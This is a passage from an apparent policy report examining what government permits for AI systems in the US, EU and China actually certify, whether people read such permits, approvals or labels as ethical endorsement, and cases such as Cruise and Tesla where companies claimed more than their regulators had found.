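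Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can later demand information, evaluate the model, impose fines and order the provider to withdraw it. But the provider does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

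The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to carry out these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, a company has to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. It also writes a report on each model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable, and sends the report to the Commission's AI Office, which doesn't sign off on the model.

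By signing the code, a company publicly commits to a particular method, and officials and critics can hold it to that, but signing does not show that the company has followed the method. According to the code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission said that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. A new signatory could therefore fall well short of its commitments without officials counting this as a breach.

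Refusing to sign is also weak evidence. A company might refuse because it plans to cut corners, or because its lawyers think the code goes further than the law. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies still have to obey the Act, and may show by other means that they do.

### Registration in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs two overlapping procedures. One, in force since 2022, covers influential recommendation algorithms. It requires a company to describe the algorithm's type and use and submit a self-assessment within ten working days after starting the service.

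China's procedure for generative AI, introduced in 2023, is more demanding. A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public must assess its security and, in practice, complete registration before launch. Officials review the assessment and can test the model. An app that only uses another company's registered model goes through a simpler process. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank wary of government vetting, calls this a licensing regime in which the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may say.

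A 2024 technical document from a national standards committee indicates what the tests involve. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and threats to state power. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. In a third, it may refuse at most 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so that companies can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

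These tests are closer to a pass mark than anything in the American or European rules for general-purpose models. Some of them concern recognised ethical problems, but others measure political obedience. A chatbot that answers frankly about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would risk failing, though most people outside China would consider honesty on the subject a virtue. Registration can therefore be good evidence that a chatbot avoids certain content without showing much about whether it treats its users well.

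When the regulator published its first list of registered blockchain services in 2019, it said that registration was not an endorsement of the companies or their products, and that nobody could use it for commercial purposes. It reportedly attaches the same warning to its notices on algorithms, though this is harder to confirm. But since 2024 it has also told companies to display the name and registration number of the model behind a public AI service. A user who sees that number without the warning may well assume that the government vouches for the chatbot.

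The table below applies the eight standards to government testing in the United States, the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, and China's registration of chatbots. "Tested" means officials measure something without a known pass mark.

| Standard | US testing | EU duties | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| User safety | Not covered, apart from national security risks | Declared for large-scale risks | Checked for harmful content |
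| Bystander safety | Tested for risks such as cyber-attacks | Declared for large-scale risks | Checked for harmful content |
| Real benefit | Not covered | Not covered | Mostly not covered |
| Fairness across groups | Not covered | No separate test | Checked for discriminatory content; equal performance not covered |
| Privacy | Not covered | Not covered; data protection law applies separately | Declared for training data; checked for some answers |
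| Consent and notice | Not covered | Not covered; separate rules require chatbots to identify themselves as AI | Declared in the terms of service |
| Honest marketing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Accountability with redress | Not covered | Declared for incident reporting; compensation not covered | Declared for handling complaints; compensation not covered |

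## Do people read permission as ethical approval?

Many people think official approval of a product means more than it does. In a large American survey, 39% of adults believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs. It is much less clear whether people also take a permit as a sign that a product is ethical, and researchers have hardly tested this for AI systems. Nobody can yet say how typical the San Francisco pedestrian is in thinking that a driverless taxi's permit covers the video its cameras take of her.

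Three bodies of research bear on this question. Psychologists and economists have tested whether an act's legal status changes how people judge it, but few of their examples involve products, let alone AI. Medical researchers have asked people what FDA approval means, but mostly about the safety and benefits of drugs. Researchers who study trust in AI have shown participants labels that certify a system as trustworthy, which is a stronger claim than most permits imply.

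### Illegal acts seem worse

In *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes four experiments that she and two colleagues ran with 1,053 people in Canada. Participants read ten short scenarios set in invented countries, in which someone did something such as burn a national flag, use a racial slur, hunt deer or abandon a shopping cart. Some versions described the act as illegal and others as "not illegal". Participants rated how wrong the act was and how moral the person was on seven-point scales. In all four experiments, they judged the same act more wrong, and the person less moral, when the act was illegal.

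Dislike of deliberate defiance does not seem to fully explain the effect. In the second experiment, participants judged illegal acts more harshly even when the person had broken the law unintentionally, though they were harshest when the person had broken it on purpose. The idea that people treat a law as a summary of what their fellow citizens think may not fully explain it either, because in the third experiment the effect persisted when the laws came from a totalitarian government in which citizens had no say. *Between Law and Conscience*, an earlier version of the research, suggests that people use legality as a shortcut in moral judgement. In three of the four experiments, the effect was larger among participants who saw respect for authority as a virtue.

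The fourth experiment tested whether local opinion changes the effect of legality. Some participants learned that local residents found the act acceptable, some that residents found it unacceptable, and some nothing about residents' views. Legality mattered most when law and local opinion agreed. When they conflicted, its effect was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that legal permission may do little to raise approval of a use of AI that most people already dislike, although it doesn't prove that the effect disappeared.

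Economists have found something similar with a different method. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) studied acts that become illegal at a precise threshold. For example, a driver just over the legal blood alcohol limit is barely more dangerous than one just under it. If people rate driving as much less acceptable just over the limit, the law is probably the reason. Lane and colleagues paid participants for correctly predicting how others in the study would rate each act, so the answers describe social norms and not only private opinions.

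Their experiments with 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China showed that laws can change social norms. In an earlier paper with the same title, Lane and Nosenzo reported that laws did so "often, but not always", and that the effect varied in strength between scenarios. Goerges, Lane and colleagues found the effect again in an online sample of about 4,000 people, with little sign that it depended on gender or race.

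These studies make it fairly certain that legal status affects moral judgement, at least for some acts. But they compare lawful acts with unlawful ones, so they can't show whether permission makes an act seem better or prohibition makes it seem worse. For example, people might rate an act's wrongness as 5 out of 7 when it is illegal and 4 when it is legal. If people who were told nothing about the law would also rate it 4, the whole difference comes from prohibition and permission adds no approval, but if they would rate it 5, the difference comes from permission. Kara-Yakoubian doesn't describe a group that was told nothing about the law.

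The effect in experiments like these probably comes mostly from prohibition rather than permission. Most everyday acts are legal, so people who hear nothing about the law are likely to assume that an act is allowed, and learning that it is "not illegal" adds little. "Not illegal" also describes only what von Wright called weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. An FDA clearance or a California driverless car permit means that officials have considered a particular product, and people may reasonably give that more weight.

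### How much does being legal add?

One recent study does include a middle option between legal and illegal. For *Legality and the Ethical Frameworks of U.S. Workers*, Dinkel and Lingwall surveyed 988 employed Americans in April and May 2025. Each participant saw up to ten pairs of decisions a manager might make when facing an ethical problem, and chose the more ethical one in each pair. Every decision came with five facts, which the researchers varied at random. One was whether the decision was clearly legal, clearly illegal, or "not clearly legal or illegal". The other four concerned the decision's effects on the world, what would happen if all companies did the same, the company's profits, and its values, such as fairness and transparency.

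Because the facts varied independently, Dinkel and Lingwall could estimate how much each one changed the chance that participants would choose a decision. The table gives the approximate change in percentage points, compared with a decision for which that fact was unclear.

| Fact about the decision | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | +12 | −17 |
| Effect on the world | +11 | −11 |
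| Effect if all companies did the same | +10 | −9 |
| Company values | +9 | −11 |
| Company profits | +4 | −8 |

Legal permission does seem to make a decision look more ethical, though prohibition has a larger effect in the other direction. Being clearly legal helped a decision about as much as making the world "much better off". Of the 29 points that separated clearly legal decisions from clearly illegal ones, clear legality accounted for about two-fifths and clear illegality for about three-fifths.

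The 12 points may exaggerate how much moral approval people give to legality. The middle option described the decision as being in a legal grey area, which sounds risky, rather than leaving the law out. Participants had also read that "illegal" meant a high risk of civil or criminal liability for the company, and that employees, suppliers and customers depended on the company. A participant could therefore prefer the clearly legal decision because it protected those people from the effects of a lawsuit against the company, without thinking that the law had any bearing on right and wrong.

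Other answers in the same survey suggest that people see legality as a minimum. Of the participants, 94.0% agreed that the law was important to consider in an ethical dilemma at work, a higher share than for any of the other four considerations. But far fewer thought it ethical for a company to pay full-time staff less than the market standard but still in line with the legal minimum wage. Dinkel and Lingwall conclude that many participants treated legality as necessary but not sufficient for an ethical decision.

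This conclusion is plausible, but the wage question supports it only weakly. One scenario testing the other considerations had a company paying its suppliers more than the market rate, which sounds generous, whereas low pay sounds mean. People may have objected to the meanness without having any general view about legality. Most of the participants who thought the low pay was ethical also agreed that this was because the company was complying with the law, so compliance may be enough for a substantial minority of workers.

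The wording of a question can also make legality look more like moral approval than it is. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, 660 people judged three dilemmas about sacrificing someone for the benefit of others. The researchers varied whether the act was legal and asked for a judgement in seven ways, such as whether the act was wrong or whether the person who did it deserved blame. Legal status affected the answers to all seven questions, but had the largest effect when people were asked whether the act was impermissible. "Permissible" can mean allowed by morality or allowed by law, which may explain this result. A survey that asks whether a licensed AI system is "permissible", or perhaps even "acceptable", could therefore find strong support from people who mean only that it is legal.

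### What people think FDA approval means

Research on medicines is more direct because it measures what people believe about a real official decision. *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) reports a national online experiment with 2,944 American adults. Of these, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*), and a quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011).

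Both beliefs are wrong. In slides for a later talk, *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, Schwartz and Woloshin explain that approval means the FDA believes a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. The benefits may be small, and some serious side effects may still be unknown. The studies behind a new drug typically last about 14 weeks and involve about 450 patients. A side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear in a study of that size.

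The experiment also tested whether these beliefs affect what people choose. Participants chose between two free cholesterol drugs with the same side effects. One reduced heart attacks, while the other had been shown only to lower cholesterol. Among participants given no further explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. That rose to 71% among those who also read that nobody knew whether the other drug would help patients feel better or live longer.

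A second pair of drugs had the same known benefits and harms, but the FDA had approved one of them eight years before the other. The older drug was the safer choice because there had been more time for its rare side effects to appear. Yet 66% of participants chose the newer one. The share was 47% among those who read a short warning that rare but serious side effects may emerge after a drug goes on sale.

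These shifts of 12 and 19 percentage points are good evidence that the misunderstanding was real. If participants had already known how much approval leaves uncertain, a sentence or two about it would have changed few of their choices. Some of the 39% may have been guessing on the effectiveness question, but guessing can't account for the explanations' effect on choices. Explanations that only gave the facts worked as well as ones that also told people what to do. Even so, nearly half of the participants who read the warning chose the newer drug.

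Schwartz and Woloshin partly blamed drug advertising. They wrote that the FDA "has never required advertisements to acknowledge uncertainties inherent in all new drugs" (quoted in Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). The maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Schwartz and Woloshin thought enthusiasm for Vioxx might have been weaker if consumers had known to look for drugs with a longer safety record.

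More recent studies have found similar confusion among people with more reason to know what approval means. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a survey of 226 American pharmacists. Of these, 91.0% knew that approval typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but only 58.0% knew that it does not mean a drug is as effective as other approved drugs. And 83.0% wrongly thought that approval requires results that are clinically significant, statistically significant or both. Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted responded. If those who did were more interested in the subject than the rest, pharmacists in general may know even less.

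Patients vary more in what they take approval to mean, and misreading is common but not universal. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* describes interviews with Americans about the approval of cancer drugs. Many were roughly right, saying approval means that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks or that it is "safe and effective". Others assumed that an approved drug "helps most people" or is better than the standard treatment. Some were sceptical, and one pointed out that approval did not mean a drug would be right for them.

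All of these mistakes concern things the FDA does examine, namely whether a drug works and what harm it does. People overestimate how good the results must be for approval. Someone who concludes from a driverless car permit that the company handles bystanders' video decently makes a different mistake, because they assume officials examined something the permit doesn't cover. People who overestimate how strict the FDA is about side effects may still know that it doesn't check whether a drug company treats its staff fairly. The drug studies are therefore strong evidence that people misread approval as proof of safety and benefit, but only weak evidence that they might misread it as proof of good conduct in general.

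### What about approval of medical AI?

In a 2023 survey reported in *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo and colleagues, 2026), 982 American adults imagined that they had recently learned they had diabetes. Their doctor used an AI tool to check images of their eyes for diabetic retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. When asked how true it was that "It is important to me that the FDA has approved this AI tool", 67% said fairly or very true.

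People who were more comfortable with the tool were more likely to call FDA approval important, the opposite of what Carmona Clavijo and colleagues had expected. Each step up a four-point comfort scale multiplied the odds by 1.44, after adjusting for politics, education and other factors. The researchers suggest that even people at ease with AI may be using the FDA's process as a proxy for the tool's safety and effectiveness.

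That may be right, but the response scale could also explain the result. Participants rated comfort and the importance of approval on the same scale, from "not at all true" to "very true", and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. They would report more comfort and more interest in approval even if the two were unrelated.

The survey also didn't ask what participants thought approval meant. A person who believes the FDA checks only the tool's accuracy and a person who believes it also checks what happens to the images could both answer "very true". So the 67% shows that people want the FDA to be involved, but not that they misunderstand its role. Republicans had less than half the odds of Democrats of calling approval important, and Black participants had about half the odds of white participants.

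The paper also blurs the distinction between clearance and approval, as other specialists have done. It says that the 510(k) process provides a "publicly official stamp of approval".

### Labels that make AI seem trustworthy

Experiments with labels most closely resemble seeing an AI product with an official mark on it. The most thorough are in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 128 people, most of them living in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications. Half of them also saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what the label meant.

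Participants then rated their trust in MyJob's competence and their trust in its goodwill and integrity. The second scale included statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being" and is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether people consider an AI system ethical. The label raised trust in competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and trust in goodwill and integrity by 0.84.

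A second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label listing the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group drew up. The detailed label raised trust in competence by 2.63 points and trust in goodwill and integrity by 1.97. The simple label raised them by 2.06 and 1.53, about twice its effect in the first experiment. Both experiments recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages, so relying on the exact size of either effect would be unwise.

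The third experiment had a better sample, 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated two AI systems in turn. Half saw the detailed label on the first system and no label on the second. The other half saw no label on either system. The table shows the average ratings out of seven.

| | Label on the first system | No label on either system |
|---|---|---|
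| First system: competence | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| First system: goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 |
| First system: intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Second system: competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Second system: goodwill and integrity | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Second system: intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised trust in the first system's goodwill and integrity from slightly below the middle of the scale to somewhat above it. The effect was about the same for systems that recommend music or television series and systems that screen applications for jobs and degree courses, although participants said the screening systems mattered more to them.

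Participants who had seen the label then trusted the second system's competence less than the other group did and were less keen to use it, although the system was the same for both groups. The difference in trust in its goodwill and integrity was small enough to be chance. An unlabelled product can therefore lose trust because another product has a label, even if its maker has done nothing wrong and just hasn't applied for one.

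The gap between 5.06 and 4.27 in this experiment may reflect some suspicion of the unlabelled system as well as some extra trust in the labelled one, much as the gap between legal and illegal acts combines approval with blame. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that each unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", which could suggest that it had failed a test. The first experiment is more useful on this point, because participants who saw no label read about MyJob without being told that a label was missing.

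None of this shows that participants misread the label. They read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and the detailed label listed those criteria, including fairness and privacy. Someone who believed this had good reason to think better of the system's integrity. Believing that software cares about your well-being perhaps goes too far, but it is hard to say how literally participants meant it. To show misreading, researchers would have to certify a system for one quality, such as accuracy, and find that people inferred another, such as privacy.

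Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, offer a little evidence of this kind. They used a real label that a Swiss foundation awards to digital services that pass an audit on 35 criteria in four categories: security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Of 12 people interviewed, 11 indicated that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two did for fair user interaction. That definition includes treating all users equally and not using their data to charge them different prices, but most interviewees had evidently understood "fair" differently. The most plainly ethical category was therefore the one they misunderstood most, though 12 people are too few to show how common this is.

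Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, who rated AI systems before and after learning that the systems had the label. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses, such as recommending music. The survey had no control group, and people rated the same systems twice within 15 minutes, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and raised their ratings to please them.

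Of the 302 people surveyed, 214 said they would be more likely to accept an AI system's decision if the system had a label, but only 167 agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 47 people were more willing to accept a labelled system's decisions without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns. Some may have thought it addressed part of the problem, which would be reasonable. Others may have been reassured more by the existence of a label than by anything it certified.

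Some interviewees saw this danger themselves and warned that a label with no accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". They also noticed that the label did not explain the ethical reasoning behind the auditors' decision to approve using AI for a particular purpose. That objection applies equally to most of the permits in the earlier sections.

### Labels that change very little

Other researchers found that similar labels had almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an automated financial adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser as unbiased. Others read a much stronger assurance, that a mathematical proof guaranteed the adviser would take their preferences into account. Neither clearly changed how much people trusted the adviser or how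 much money they gave it. Learning later whether their investment had succeeded or failed affected their trust far more.

In *In seal we trust?* (2024), Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect people's trust in the systems, but did increase it among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust in government AI projects. Their existing privacy concerns and their trust in government and AI predicted their answers better.

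Tausch and colleagues mention that a label may raise trust only when trust starts below a certain level, which could reconcile the results. Hiring software might benefit because people are wary of it, while a financial adviser from an online bank might already seem respectable enough. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Swiss participants already trusted the low-stakes systems fairly well, and the label still increased their trust.

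Who awards the label and how much people learn about it probably matter more. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in the third experiment that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system, and Scharowski and colleagues explained their label's criteria in detail. Real buyers rarely get this much explanation. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), responsible authorities and personal experience seemed to be the two biggest sources of trust in AI. One interviewee thought there had to be "something centralized" so that not everyone could make up their own label.

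This makes it hard to predict how people will respond to the CE marking on AI systems. Under the AI Act, the maker of hiring software will assess its own product and apply the marking. People who know this may give the marking little weight, while others may assume an official laboratory tested the product, since nothing in the marking indicates otherwise. Experiments with a label that lists seven ethical requirements can't show which reaction will be more common.

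### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied whether an AI system has a permit and then measured whether people think the system is ethical. Related research includes *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), which investigates why people find some uses of AI morally acceptable and others not, but does not set out to study the influence of legal status.

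A permit may make an AI system seem more ethical, since clear legality made business decisions look more ethical to American workers and a label made hiring software seem better intentioned. But the effect may be small, because many people treat legality as a minimum, seals often do nothing for people who distrust the issuer, and the best-documented mistakes about approval are overestimates of qualities that officials do check. The evidence supports saying that people tend to overestimate how safe and effective approved medicines are, but it is still a guess that they regard licensed AI as ethical.

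This would not be hard to test. Researchers could describe the same driverless taxi to four groups of people. The first would hear nothing about its legal status, the second that no rule forbids it, the third that the state has granted it a permit, and the fourth that it has a permit, along with a short, accurate account of what the permit covers. Everyone would then rate the taxi on each of the eight standards and say how ethical they thought it was overall.

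The study would need only about 1,000 people across four groups, roughly as many as took part in the survey about eye screening. Trust ratings in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much variation, each group would need roughly 16 × 1.2² / 0.3², or about 256 people, to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. That is about how much the second system's competence rating fell when the first had a label.

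The fourth group would be the most informative. Suppose people who hear about the permit rate the taxi company higher on privacy than people who hear nothing. They may have mistakenly assumed that officials checked its privacy practices. Or they may have reasoned, perhaps sensibly, that a company careful enough to get a permit is probably careful with video too. If the higher rating disappears once people learn what the permit covers, the mistaken assumption is the more likely explanation.

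## Do firms claim more from a permit than it proves?

Some firms do, but in the best-documented cases they exaggerated what a product could do or what a regulator was about to decide. There is little evidence that a company has used a narrow permit to look ethical and faced fewer questions as a result. In medicine, where researchers have checked marketing against the public record of what the FDA had cleared, most of it matched.

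### What legitimacy laundering means

Legitimacy laundering means using a narrow permit to gain a broader moral standing that the permit process did not assess. The term is not established in law or social science, but the idea overlaps with two better-known charges.

Ethics washing is when a company or government adopts ethical principles mainly to look responsible or to put off regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the panel that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, applied the term to those guidelines after the panel dropped its proposed "red lines". Audit washing, which Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu described in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, is when a company commissions a narrow or weak audit and presents it as proof that its system has no problems. In 2021, for example, the hiring-software company HireVue announced that an outside audit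 had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the auditors had looked at only one use of the assessments.

A company writes its own principles and usually picks its own auditor, so sceptics have an obvious reason to discount both. A misleading claim about a permit may be harder to spot because the permit comes from the state.

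Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, described a slower process that requires no false claim. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers responded with visible procedures, such as written policies, grievance systems and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until having them seemed to amount to compliance. Some reduced discrimination and others changed little, but judges came to accept their existence as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly. In 2011 Edelman and four colleagues studied about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such procedures increasingly often.

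This is known as symbolic compliance, and AI rules give firms many opportunities for it. The EU AI Act requires a quality management system, and California requires a safety case. A firm can do serious work to meet either requirement or just produce well-formatted documents, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

The charge of legitimacy laundering is easy to make, so a case should have to pass three tests:

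1. The company's claim exceeds the scope of the permit.
2. The audience believes the claim.
3. Scrutiny falls as a result.

A robotaxi company with a California deployment permit can truthfully advertise that "the state has licensed our cars". If it advertises that "the state has found our cars safer than human drivers", it claims more than the permit proves, because California assesses only whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk. The company gains nothing from this claim if nobody believes it. If people believe it but journalists, officials and customers keep asking the same questions, the company gains some goodwill but doesn't escape any accountability.

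Anyone with the permit and the advertisement can check whether a firm claimed more than the permit proves. It is harder to establish whether customers believed the claim. Experiments with trust labels make this plausible, but they don't show what a particular company's customers thought. It is harder still to establish whether the claim affected scrutiny of the firm, because an observer has to estimate how much scrutiny there would have been without it.

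### Medical AI and its marketing

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) is the most systematic comparison of devices' marketing with their public 510(k) summaries. It covers 119 devices with significant software that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. The paper calls a device discrepant if its marketing claimed AI, or used closely related language, but its summary didn't mention AI and the FDA's list of AI devices didn't include the device. It calls a device contentious if the marketing only hinted at AI, with words such as "smart".

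| Category | Devices |
|---|---|
| Consistent: AI or a diagnostic algorithm in the summary, and marketing to match | 44 |
| Consistent: no AI in either | 52 |
| Contentious | 8 |
| Discrepant | 15 |

Of the 119 devices, 96 (81%) were consistent. (The paper's abstract gives 84%, which counts each contentious device as half consistent.) But 52 of those 96 had no mention of AI anywhere, which left little room for a discrepancy. Among the other 67 devices, 15 (22%) were discrepant and another 8 (12%) were contentious. These figures would matter more than the 81% to a buyer considering a device advertised as AI.

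The NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, was one device whose marketing did not match its clearance. The company advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", but the clearance summary mentioned an algorithm and not AI.

Some of these mismatches may have an innocent explanation. The company might have explained its AI fully in the confidential application and left it out of the summary. Or the marketing department might have given an ordinary algorithm a fashionable name, which is misleading but doesn't mean the device does anything the FDA didn't review. Clark and colleagues say they did not aim to show that companies were selling unsafe devices. They could not retrieve summaries for 2,400 of the 3,500 devices they screened, and often found little marketing material, so the percentages may not hold for cleared devices in general. Nobody appears to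 have repeated the count since, though the number of AI devices has grown greatly.

The discrepant devices come close to passing the first test, because their makers advertised something absent from the public clearance record. But a company that says its device uses AI is describing technology, not claiming that the FDA found the device fair or that it respects patients' privacy. Clark and colleagues write that clearance "implies endorsement of safety and effectiveness", but they did not ask buyers what they inferred from clearance.

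In an invited commentary, the Stanford physician Nigam Shah and his co-authors worried that developers would learn there is no penalty for misleading marketing, because the FDA finds marketing hard to police even for drugs (reported in Craven 2023, *Study*). Their worry is reasonable, but the lack of scrutiny they describe comes from the agency's limited reach and would exist whether or not anyone believed the marketing.

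### Claiming to be "FDA approved"

US regulations forbid a company from calling its cleared device "FDA approved", which is a claim about the permit itself. The law firm Goodwin searched the FDA's database of warning letters from 2017 to late 2022 and found four that cited the rule. In most of the violations, companies had written "FDA approved" on their websites or listed their clearances under the heading "FDA Approvals".

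In another 13 letters, the FDA cited the parallel rule about registration, which involves no review of the product. Twelve of these letters concerned masks and antibody tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. In nearly all of those twelve cases, the company's website displayed a "certificate of FDA registration" issued by a third party, often with the FDA's logo and US flag motifs. Some certificates carried a disclaimer that registration did not mean approval, but the FDA repeatedly found that the disclaimers didn't help because readers could easily overlook them.

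These certificates are the clearest example of a filing made to look like an official endorsement. But they weren't for AI products, and they implied that officials had approved the product, not that the company was ethical.

Four letters in nearly six years is very few, given that the FDA clears around 3,000 devices a year. It could mean that few companies make the false claim, or that the agency rarely acts on it. We can't tell which from the number of letters, because it reflects how often the agency enforces the rule rather than how often companies break it.

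### When a company is right to cite its permit

A company that cites its permit accurately gives buyers useful information. A hospital choosing between two sepsis alarms should want to know that officials have examined the accuracy of only one. If companies could not mention clearance, buyers could not tell those that had gone through review from those that had avoided it, and companies would gain less from review.

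An accurate statement can still mislead. If many people believe that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, a company can benefit from that belief by printing "FDA approved" and nothing else. The company hasn't lied or created the misunderstanding, so calling this laundering would be harsh. But a company that knows how its customers read the phrase could add a sentence about what officials checked. Brief explanations changed people's choices in the experiments with drugs, so the sentence would be useful.

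### Cruise

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let the robotaxi company Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Until then, it could charge only at night and in part of the city. Cruise called the new service a "historic industry milestone" that would challenge "an unsafe, inaccessible transportation status quo". A few weeks earlier, it had run full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers".

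The state had not found Cruise's cars safer than human drivers, though a reader could easily conclude that it had by putting these together. John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted in favour, said officials did not yet have the data to make that comparison. Cruise based its safety claims on its own crash statistics and didn't attribute them to the state, so it only hinted that the permit showed more than it did.

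A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said it learned of the dragging later from another agency, and it received the full video from Cruise on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

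Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, concluded that staff had meant to rely on the full video to show officials what happened, but that a poor internet connection probably stopped some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The lawyers did not find that staff had set out to deceive the DMV, but they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to NHTSA, and agreed to pay $500,000.

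This was a serious failure of honesty but not legitimacy laundering, because Cruise misled officials about a crash rather than the public about a permit. Still, for up to ten days after the meeting, Cruise held valid permits while the DMV lacked a fact that later led it to suspend them. Anyone who took those permits as current evidence of safety was relying on incomplete information from the company.

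### Tesla and the regulator's silence

In its case against Tesla over product names, California's DMV alleged that from May 2021 the company had misled buyers by advertising driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although a person had to supervise the car at all times. Tesla's website also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

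After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings that December but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the suspension of the sales licence began. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising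 ruling*.

Tesla's advertising exaggerated what its cars could do rather than what a permit proved, but its defence appealed to the regulator's approval. In a December 2023 filing, the company argued that it had "relied upon" the DMV's "implicit approval of these brand names", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The DMV had looked into "Autopilot" in 2014, and into that name and others in 2017, and had taken no action either time. Tesla also said that in 2016 the department had considered banning terms such as "self-driving" from advertising and decided against it, according to Automotive News Europe.

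In von Wright's terms, Tesla was treating weak permission as strong. Its point about fairness had some merit, because a company that an agency has investigated twice without consequences has some reason to think it is within the law. But an agency may drop an inquiry because it lacks staff or evidence or has more urgent work. The DMV's seven years of silence were poor evidence that officials thought the name was lawful, and even poorer evidence that it was honest, since the silence made buyers no less likely to misunderstand it.

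A lawsuit by Tesla customers shows how hard it can be to prove what an audience believed. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action over "Full Self-Driving" because nothing proved that all the buyers had seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

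### A "Robotaxi" with a driver

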